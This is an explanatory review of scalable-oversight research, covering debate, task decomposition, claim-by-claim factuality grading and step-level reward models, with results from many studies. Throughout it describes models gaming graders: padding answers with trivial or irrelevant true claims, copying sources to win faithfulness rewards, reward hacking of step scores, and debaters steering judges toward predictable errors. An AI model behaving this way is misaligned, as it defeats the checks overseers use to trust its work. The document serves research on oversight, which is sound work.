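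In debate, the judge rules on only one leaf, so a judge who errs at random would be wrong 1% of the time. But the debaters choose the leaf. Suppose the judge always wrongly rejects the same 1% of sound functions, and the debaters can predict which ones. A dishonest reviewer needs only one such function among the 100, and there is a 63% chance that at least one exists. Unless the other debater can talk the judge out of the mistake, flawless code again passes only 37% of the time. Debate then saves the judge ten hours but is no more reliable than a full check.

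### Errors that repetition does not fix

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes letting one debater overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1%, as a partial remedy for predictable mistakes of this kind. The other debater can then win only with an argument that still holds when those answers are overruled.

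It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should refer to. If judges are wrong about 1% of a million everyday questions, they are wrong about 10,000 of them, and trained debaters might steer almost every debate towards one of those. Developers can observe which questions debates reach, so they could instead measure how often judges are wrong about those questions. But there may be no gold labels to check the judges against.

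One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to estimate the error rate by giving larger teams of experts more time. Another is to raise the permitted share until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. The second method chooses the limit to keep the system useful, so it doesn't show that the limit is safe.

### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Some questions stay difficult no matter how finely they are split. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise this objection to using decomposition to supervise AI systems that do safety research. (Irving, who helped devise debate, is a co-author.) Suppose such a system has to assess whether a new model is scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. Part of the task is deciding how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree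 about this, but the 2018 proposals assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how often this holds for safety research. When the conclusion depends on every part being right, the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose a judge who reads whole code changes approves 70% of the flawless ones. If the judge instead has to approve each of 100 parts, matching that rate requires 99.6% accuracy on each part. With ten parts, 96.5% is enough. A finer split is therefore worthwhile only if accuracy on each part rises enough to offset the larger number of parts.

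Combining the verdicts can require judgement too. Suppose ten papers examine whether a new model is scheming, and each halves the odds that it is. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the risk to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and therefore provide no evidence, the risk is about 5%, some 50 times higher, even if each paper reports its own results correctly.

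A debate that searches for one false leaf may miss this problem, because every leaf could be true. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work when the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases. An opponent could challenge the claim that the ten papers are independent, but the judge would then have to estimate how much the papers share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be unreliable on that kind of question.

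## Do people and models get right answers when the work is split?

Splitting a question can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a tourist wants to know whether two museums will fit into one afternoon, and asks only how long each visit takes. This is a bad split, because both answers can be right and still not settle the question without the travel time between the museums. A wrong leaf is a wrong answer to one of the smaller questions, such as how long a visit takes. A bad recombination is a mistake in putting correct answers together, such as adding up the times wrongly. More careful judges can correct a wrong leaf but not a bad split, because they only answer the questions they are given.

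### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge claims about a text they had not read. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false. Another expert added quotations from the review to rebut each step of that case.

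Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the case consisted of several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations, while others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Each judge was meant to see only one step of a case, and at least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

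| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a case with subclaims (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The depth-2 method rarely accepted a false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Its lead over depth 1 is too small to show that the extra level of splitting helped.

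Even these figures are generous, because Ought chose the rules for combining verdicts after seeing the data, with a different rule for each depth. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the choice of rule greatly affected accuracy, which was 55% at depth 2 under another rule. Ought also didn't ask anyone to judge a whole argument at once, so the experiment suggests that seeing evidence helps but doesn't show whether judging it piece by piece works as well as judging it together.

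Ought's analysis of the mistakes is more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, but the expert arguing against the claim could not fit that evidence into a short quotation. The judges misjudged the claim because splitting the task had removed the context they needed.

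Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of its politics. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic approach to history. Judges missed this gap and wrongly accepted that the subclaims together supported the claim. The expert rebutting the claim could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

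Some true claims failed because the task was split badly. For example, a reviewer might make a film sound good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph without praising it directly, so no single quotation shows that the review is positive. Ought suggested using larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but had not yet tried either.

### Passing unfinished work to a stranger

Ought also helped with an earlier experiment in which people produced answers instead of judging them. In *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone new. The organisers expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

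The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so some chains probably ended too early to succeed. The longest chain had plenty of time, since 41 people spent nearly seven hours on it in total. It probably failed partly because nobody corrected one wrong line of code.

Finding that line required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was rarely enough for both. Splitting the work into ten-minute turns is a bad split because it doesn't produce parts that a newcomer can do alone. One participant recalled in a comment on the post that reading the problem and the earlier attempts sometimes took the whole turn. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

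The players were inexperienced, and the organisers did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone. The result shows how a relay can fail, but not how much worse it is than working alone.

### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, a task that raters could not judge quickly, by splitting it into parts. The books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

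A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage in up to 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of combining. The model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book, which gave it some context.

Raters compared pairs of summaries from individual stages, and the researchers trained a reward model and then the policy on their choices. Raters judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was a passage from the book in the first stage and a set of the model's own summaries in later stages. The researchers estimate that a judgement from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

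For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries also sometimes scored 5 or 6, but on average they were considerably better than the model's.

Summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries at any single stage, because mistakes from each round carried over into the next. Many read like lists of events. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary follows him from high school in Hawaii to the White House, while the model's best summary begins with his election in 2008. The model failed to keep the narrative when it combined the summaries of its parts. A separate model that answered questions about stories also did better with the summaries from the second-to-last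 round than with the final summary, although the earlier ones contained more text.

Splitting the text caused other mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and reported that he proposed marriage. A rater who also saw only that passage could easily approve the summary. In later rounds the raters saw only summaries, so a new summary that repeated the mistake would look accurate.

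Wu and colleagues suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but did not try it. Raters might still miss a clue in a mystery novel that seems trivial until the last chapter, or a resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter summary, because they would have to know that such details mattered before looking for them.

More training on the combining steps didn't solve the problem either. Models trained on all parts of the tree did about as well as models trained only on the opening passages and one summary that combined them. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspect that mistakes in early summaries made the later stages harder to learn, but they didn't investigate this thoroughly.

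### Splitting a task for a language model

Researchers can compare split and unsplit work directly in models, because running the same model both ways takes little effort. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. The model either answered immediately or worked outwards from the innermost bracket, rewriting the problem after each operation. For example, (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 becomes (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6 and finally −30.

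| Depth of nesting | Correct when answering immediately | Correct when working in steps | Step-by-step responses with missing, extra or unreadable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 46.3% |

Working in steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and nearly eleven times as accurate at depth 3. But its accuracy still fell from 66% at depth 1 to 17% at depth 3, since one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. The rules of arithmetic had supplied a perfect split, so the errors came from later stages. Some were wrong leaves, meaning mistakes in a single operation. Others were bad recombinations, in which the model worked out a bracket but garbled the expression when it wrote the result back in. In longer sums, the model often left brackets unbalanced.

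In a harder version, the model had to work out which smaller calculations a function depended on, do them separately and combine the results. Accuracy fell from 22% at depth 1 to 0.9% at depth 3. When the model answered immediately, accuracy was 2.8% at depth 1 and zero at depth 3. Faulty instructions may partly explain these low scores. The example prompt that EleutherAI published shows *g*(5) depending on *f*(3) and *f*(7), but under the definition just above, it depends on *f*(6) and *f*(2), so a model that copied the example would learn to split problems incorrectly.

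Worked solutions broken into steps didn't help GPT-3 with a set of mathematical word problems. It got about 22% right after seeing them, and guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI thinks the solutions left out the hardest part, which is working out from the words which calculation to do.

A model may answer every subquestion correctly and still get the whole question wrong. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which, of the questions whose subquestions a model had all answered correctly, it got about 40% wrong. Having the model write out and answer follow-up questions reduced that share.

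### Finding the step that failed

Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought, built decompositions by trial and error. They split a task, ran it on examples with known answers, traced each failure to a step and then changed that step. One task was to read a report of a medical trial and say whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. The researchers compared several methods on reports they had held back:

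| Method | Did the trial use a placebo? | What was the placebo? |
|---|---|---|
| Find one relevant paragraph, then answer | 71% | 25% |
| Read the paper in a single prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |
| Search for keywords | 94% | 10% |

The comparison with a single prompt is the best evidence here that splitting can improve answers to realistic questions. The test is small, though, with 48 trials for the first question and 20 for the second. For the first question, a simple keyword search did nearly as well as the decomposition.

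Whenever the simplest method misjudged whether a trial used a placebo, it had failed to find the clearest paragraph. The researchers tried two fixes. The first imitated their own reasoning by having the model list the groups of patients and decide whether any had received a placebo. The second asked the same question about every paragraph and combined the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the second, so a split that seems natural to people may not be the one that helps a model.

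Another task was to report how well patients had adhered to their treatment. The simplest method got 53% right. Accuracy rose to 77% when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, so failing to find the evidence caused many of the errors. In the remaining cases, the model had the evidence but combined it into a wrong or incomplete answer, for example by reporting that adherence was good but leaving out the figures.

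Their final method reached 70% accuracy. A better way of finding paragraphs added the first eight points of the improvement, and showing the model examples of good answers added the other nine. But adding a step that discarded less relevant paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. The final method also raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers on language processing.

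All of this depended on gold labels, which showed Reppert and colleagues which answers were wrong and therefore which records to search for a faulty step. On a task whose answers can't be verified, a developer could read the same kind of records but wouldn't know which ones to search. The developer would have to recognize a faulty step from the step alone, which Ought's judges had often failed to do.

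### Trading accuracy for reasoning that people can check

Checking a model's steps is useful only if its answer depends on them. A model may write a sensible explanation for an answer it chose for another reason, such as a hint from the user. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into parts makes this less likely. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, some requiring several steps.

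To tell whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model could ask when each band formed and compare the dates. In one version, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question. In another, it wrote the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. The researchers compared both with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

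| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after the researchers inserted a mistake | Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the model answered the subquestions separately, but by only 0.4 points when it used subquestions in one text, so most of the loss seems to come from hiding the context. However, hiding the context also protected the model from bad suggestions. If a user says that Paramore probably formed first, a copy of the model that sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?" can't be swayed by that opinion.

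The sensitivity to inserted mistakes suggests that the model was using its written steps, which gives a judge a reason to check them. But it also means that a wrong leaf is more likely to make the final answer wrong. With chain of thought, the model usually gave the same answer after the researchers inserted a mistake, so a judge who found a mistake in its reasoning would learn less about whether the answer was right.

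The study also found that the model sometimes split questions badly or combined the answers badly. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. At other times the answers to the subquestions supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, and they didn't ask people to find errors in its reasoning. Their results show that splitting can make the steps more relevant to the answer, but not that a judge would use those steps successfully.

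### What stronger models can and cannot fix

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. A model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will get more of the smallest subtasks right, and one that can read a whole novel doesn't need to summarise it in 200 pieces.

Such improvements also weaken the practical case for splitting. GPT-3 could hardly do nested sums without it, whereas the newer model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested was most accurate when it reasoned in one continuous text. The tasks were too different to establish a trend, but Reppert and colleagues argued in 2023 that splitting gave better results only because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected models trained on final results to do better than splitting unless the tools for building decompositions improved. If they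 are right, a developer who still splits the work may have to accept less accurate answers in return for steps that people can inspect.

Stronger models help a judge less when the judge sees only one part. Someone who reads a single passage of *Pride and Prejudice* cannot tell whether it describes a dance or a proposal, however capable the model that summarised it. A stronger model might choose better parts and include the missing context, but the judge would then depend on the model to decide what to show.

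## Can an answer be graded claim by claim?

A developer can also let a model write a whole answer, then have another model list the factual claims in it and look for evidence on each one. The reward depends on how many claims have support. The judge only has to decide whether a source supports a short statement, so it doesn't need to know the subject.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the approach by checking the claims in biographies against Wikipedia. It split the text into units smaller than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims using web searches and covers other topics. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

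### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist: "Ingrid Solberg was a remarkable woman. She grew up in Bergen and later taught in Oslo. Her work on enzymes won her the Halden Prize in 1962." The tools differ in detail, but a full check has six steps:

1. Find the sentences that evidence could settle. The first sentence is an opinion, so the checker drops it.
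2. Rewrite the others to stand alone, replacing "she" with "Ingrid Solberg". This restores some of the context whose loss misled Ought's judges.
3. Split them into subclaims. Here there are five: Solberg grew up in Bergen, she taught in Oslo, she won the Halden Prize, she won it in 1962, and she won it for her work on enzymes.
4. Search for evidence on each subclaim.
5. Decide whether the evidence supports it.
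6. Combine the verdicts. If Solberg actually won the prize in 1964, four of the five subclaims have support.

Min and colleagues first had people check the claims, which cost about $4 per biography. By their count, sources supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. They then automated the check, and the automated estimates of a model's overall score came within two percentage points of the human figures.

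If a source supports *S* of the *T* claims in an answer, the usual scores are

$$P=\frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

*P* is factual precision, the share of claims with support, and is what FActScore reports. *R*_K, or recall at *K*, compares the number of supported claims with a target, *K*, that the researchers choose. Precision alone favours answers that say very little, so F1 at *K* combines it with recall and is low if either is low.

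### Rewarding the obvious

With *K* set to 10, three answers to a request for a biography would score as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1 at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative biography with two errors | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One trivial true claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Ten trivial true claims | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting supported claims penalises an answer that makes only one trivial claim, but not an answer that makes ten. A model could beat the useful biography on both measures by listing trivial claims, such as that Solberg was a person, had parents and lived in the twentieth century.

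Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily models learn this by training two of them to write obvious statements about people. GPT-2, which has very little factual knowledge, then scored 82% on FActScore, while the much stronger Mistral-7B scored 54% when it wrote ordinary biographies. SAFE, which looks for evidence with a search engine, also gave GPT-2's obvious statements a higher score (70%) than Mistral's ordinary biographies (62%).

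Their remedy is a filter that keeps only informative claims that don't repeat one another. It discards any claim that follows from a bland statement such as "this is a person". With the filter, GPT-2's score fell from 82% to under 1%, while scores for the ordinary biographies fell by only about four points.

But a claim can be informative and true yet irrelevant to the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A grader can use an encyclopedia to check that each of those facts is true, but not to decide whether they belong in the answer.

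The score therefore needs a measure of relevance, which brings back the kind of judgement that claim checking was supposed to avoid. Min and colleagues' biography checkers discarded claims they considered irrelevant, which made up about 15% of PerplexityAI's output. SAFE also has a relevance check. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriScore's developers left this step out because it removed too many claims worth checking. When Amatya and colleagues added their own relevance filter and compared it with human verdicts, it matched them on about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

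### Training on claim-level rewards

Chen and colleagues, at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions, using VeriScore to reward the answers. The original tool took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. Their reward for a correctly formatted answer was

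$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu W$$

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third rewards relevance, where *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

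| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

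Rewarding precision and detail produced the most precise answers, with far more supported claims than the original model's, but GPT-4o chose these answers least often. Chen and colleagues found that the model had padded them with general truths that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to the reward lowered precision by a few points, but GPT-4o chose the resulting answers slightly more than half the time. This version, the study's main result, raised precision by 23 points and the number of supported claims by 23%.

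Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed here. Part of the reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which, as Amatya and colleagues point out, gives longer answers a higher score when precision is equal. An answer with a single claim earns 0.5 if that claim is supported, while an answer with ten claims earns 0.91 if all ten are supported.

The same term can let padding raise the total reward even when the reward includes relevance. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 18/21, or 0.86. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so if the padding makes the answer lose the comparison, it loses 0.1 but gains 0.13. With 29 supported claims out of 40, which is typical of their trained model, ten such claims add only about 0.06, so padding that makes the answer lose the comparison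 lowers the total reward.

A serious caveat to these gains is that Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to train the model and to measure its precision. They ran it with a different language model for each purpose. This guards against some quirks of a particular checker but not against weaknesses of the method, and no people checked the results.

Other rewards can favor answers with fewer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a factual reward that gives a point only if every claim in the answer has support. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims earns the point only 36% of the time. The full reward also includes a penalty based on information density.

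When a model has to answer from a supplied document, copying is the safest strategy, because the document always supports a copied sentence. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models exploit faithfulness rewards by copying, and that common defences only shift the problem. It also cites an earlier study of AI search engines, in which systems with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

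### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual, including the one from Meta, and none fully matched its published results. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same tests, no method gave a substantial improvement. Meta's method produced the only credible gain on long answers, which was 1.7 points of F1 on biographies after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims.

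This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because Amatya and colleagues gave Meta's method only a tenth of the original training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In the original set-up, this limited training raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9% and reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 12.1 to 10.9. A full-length run might do much better, but nobody outside Meta has yet confirmed the 23-point gain.

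FAITH, another of the five methods, shows the effect of rewarding brevity. Its reward suits short questions with known answers. When Amatya and colleagues asked the trained model for biographies, it wrote about one sentence for each, containing 0.6 checkable claims on average. Of all the models on this task, it had the highest precision and the lowest F1.

They also found that Meta's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, so it favours padding. But the short training run with this reward doesn't show that it made padding more common. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it, and the range across all the methods that produced full-length biographies was 36% to 46%.

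### Training the model that splits the text

The score also depends on how the checker splits the answer. If the checker treats the Halden Prize sentence as one claim, the wrong date makes the whole claim unsupported, and Solberg's biography scores two out of three, or 0.67. If the checker splits the sentence into three claims, only the date is unsupported, and the biography scores four out of five, or 0.8.

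Existing tools differ widely in how finely they split a text into claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several on the same texts. FActScore's method produced 22.9 subclaims per text on average, VeriScore's 8.3 and a trained system called DyDecomp 1.7. Splitting very finely can produce useless claims, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date, while splitting very coarsely can hide an error among true statements.

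Magomere and colleagues trained a model to split text into subclaims, using a method called Distill-Align-Decompose. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate about 13,700 splits by a much larger model. The smaller model had to find the checkable part of a sentence, make it stand alone, note any relationships that affected its meaning, such as cause or order in time, and then write the subclaims.

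Reinforcement learning followed, on about 2,300 texts with known verdicts. The reward was the sum of three scores between 0 and 1. One checked the format of the output. Another came from a language model that used a checklist to judge the subclaims, for example on whether each kept the necessary qualifications. The third measured whether the split led a separate fact-checking model, the verifier, to the right verdict:

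$$r_{\text{verifier}}=1-(\bar p-\ell)^2$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the text is factual and 0 if it isn't, and *p̄* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the subclaims. Suppose the verifier gives the sentence "Solberg won the Halden Prize in 1962" a 60% chance of being true. The date is wrong, so ℓ is 0, and leaving the sentence whole earns a reward of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If the model splits the sentence into one subclaim about the prize and one about the date, the verifier might give the first 95% and the second 10%. The geometric mean is then 31%, and the reward rises to about 0.9.

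The trained model scored 71.8% across six tests on macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. Before training, the same model scored 69.2% with the instructions alone. VeriScore's method scored 69.8% and FActScore's 65.5%. A model 50 times larger reached 71.1% with the same instructions, so the main benefit may be lower cost. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the trained model's balanced accuracy was only 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

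Optimising for the verifier alone backfired. In one run without the checklist or the initial imitation, the model split text less. Its score rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in its training data, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on a different set of questions. DyDecomp, which also learned from a verifier, left most texts nearly whole and caught only 8% of the unsupported Copilot answers, while Magomere and colleagues' full method caught half.

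A better splitter improves the judge's performance, but Magomere and colleagues needed known verdicts to train their splitter. They also tested it on existing text, not on answers from a policy learning to exploit it.

Splitting an answer into claims can be inconsistent even without an opponent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical less than half the time. They also found that the choice of *K* could change F1 by more than ten points for the same answers.

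### True claims that mislead

Suppose a journal retracted Solberg's most famous paper because she had invented the data. A biography that omits the retraction could still score 1.0, because every claim in it is true. F1 at *K* doesn't solve this, because it counts supported claims without considering which facts they cover. FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, so inventing a clean disciplinary record would lower the score no more than getting her home town wrong.

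*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined what happens to the facts of a news story when several language models discuss it. It found that losing caveats or counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading, even when much of the story survived. Developers could list in advance what an answer should contain, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models with a prepared checklist of facts. But a list would reveal the missing retraction only if its writer knew about the retraction.

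True statements can also mislead if they are put in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a man, Mike, who is violent towards Amy. She leaves him and later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth new story. They then measured how often various tools scored a true summary higher than a shuffled one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text, did best but reached only 64.2%.

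A stronger model might do much better at reading the whole text, but it would not help FActScore, which checks each event separately. Zheng and colleagues' own tool adds a check on the order of events, and it beat earlier claim-by-claim tools by more than 8%. That check addresses one kind of false implication, but others remain. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines the lives of two men named Dick Hanley, a football coach and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every claim about "Dick Hanley", so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although no such man existed.

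The method of Magomere and colleagues is designed to preserve relationships between facts, but when it splits a sentence, it uses only two sentences on either side as context. They acknowledge that it may miss relationships that extend across a whole document, which is another instance of the bad recombination problem.

### Claims that no source settles

A checker that finds no evidence for a claim usually treats it like a false one. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, seven were errors that no single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which his page didn't mention. The omission is weak evidence that the claim is false, since he may well have donated.

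Amatya and colleagues measured how often this kind of rejection is wrong. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Training on its verdicts would therefore penalise many true claims and could teach a model to stick to well-documented facts.

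Scores also depend on the source used to check the claims. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote full answers, and it changed the ranking of the methods. Switching the source affected scores more than any of the training methods did.

Claim checking is therefore most useful when the answer is already public and the judge lacks only the time to look it up. It helps much less with a new scientific result or a plan for an experiment that nobody has run. A search might confirm the background facts, but it wouldn't find a page that settles the new claim, so a checker that rejects unsupported claims would reject it even if it were true.

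## Does grading steps or checklist items hold up under training?

A judge can also split up an answer without needing a published source, by grading each step of the reasoning or checking the answer against a list of requirements. Developers have trained models on both kinds of grades, so there is evidence on whether the grades stay reliable when a model learns to exploit them.

### Grading the steps of a solution

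A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is wrong and would incorrectly turn 26/63 into 2/3. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because it rewards only the final answer, while process supervision grades every step and so penalises the crossing-out. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding only final answers can encourage models to guess and fabricate their reasoning.

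In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared grading each step with grading only the final answer on school-level math word problems. Final answers were wrong about equally often under both methods. To get the reasoning right, the researchers needed either step-by-step labels or a reward model that behaved as if it had been trained on them. Their best results cut the share of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

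Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with harder problems and about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They trained a reward model on these judgments to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score each solution, so a single bad step lowered the score. When they used the reward model to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. But the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on these scores, so it had no chance to learn to exploit them.

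The DeepSeek-R1 team tried step-level reward models in large-scale training, and in 2025 gave three reasons for abandoning them. Outside neatly laid-out calculations, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, because labels from models were not good enough and people could not label enough steps. Finally, using a learned judge led to reward hacking, and retraining it repeatedly would have made training more expensive and complicated. The team still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

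### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of this hacking to simple addition. Reinforcement learning usually values an action by the total reward that follows it. If every step earns a score, a policy can raise the total by writing more steps that score well, whether or not they help to solve the problem. Some invented scores show the effect:

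| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, four steps | 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Flawed, four steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| The flawed solution with ten trivial steps added | As above, plus ten scores of 0.95 | 12.3 | 0.1 |

The padded, flawed solution gets a far higher sum than the sound one. Cheng and colleagues therefore valued each step by the lowest score that followed, which padding cannot raise. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while models trained with the lowest score reasoned about as well as models trained with automatic answer checks, after 30% as many training steps.

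Using the lowest step score doesn't help if the judge overrates the flawed step. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by adding automatic checks for a tenth of the training problems, which reduced the hacking further but requires some problems with known answers.

### A grader for written proofs

The statement to be proved already gives the conclusion, so the reward for a proof has to depend on the argument rather than on matching a final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks proofs, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. Its verifier reads a whole proof, lists the flaws and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek first trained the verifier to match scores from human experts.

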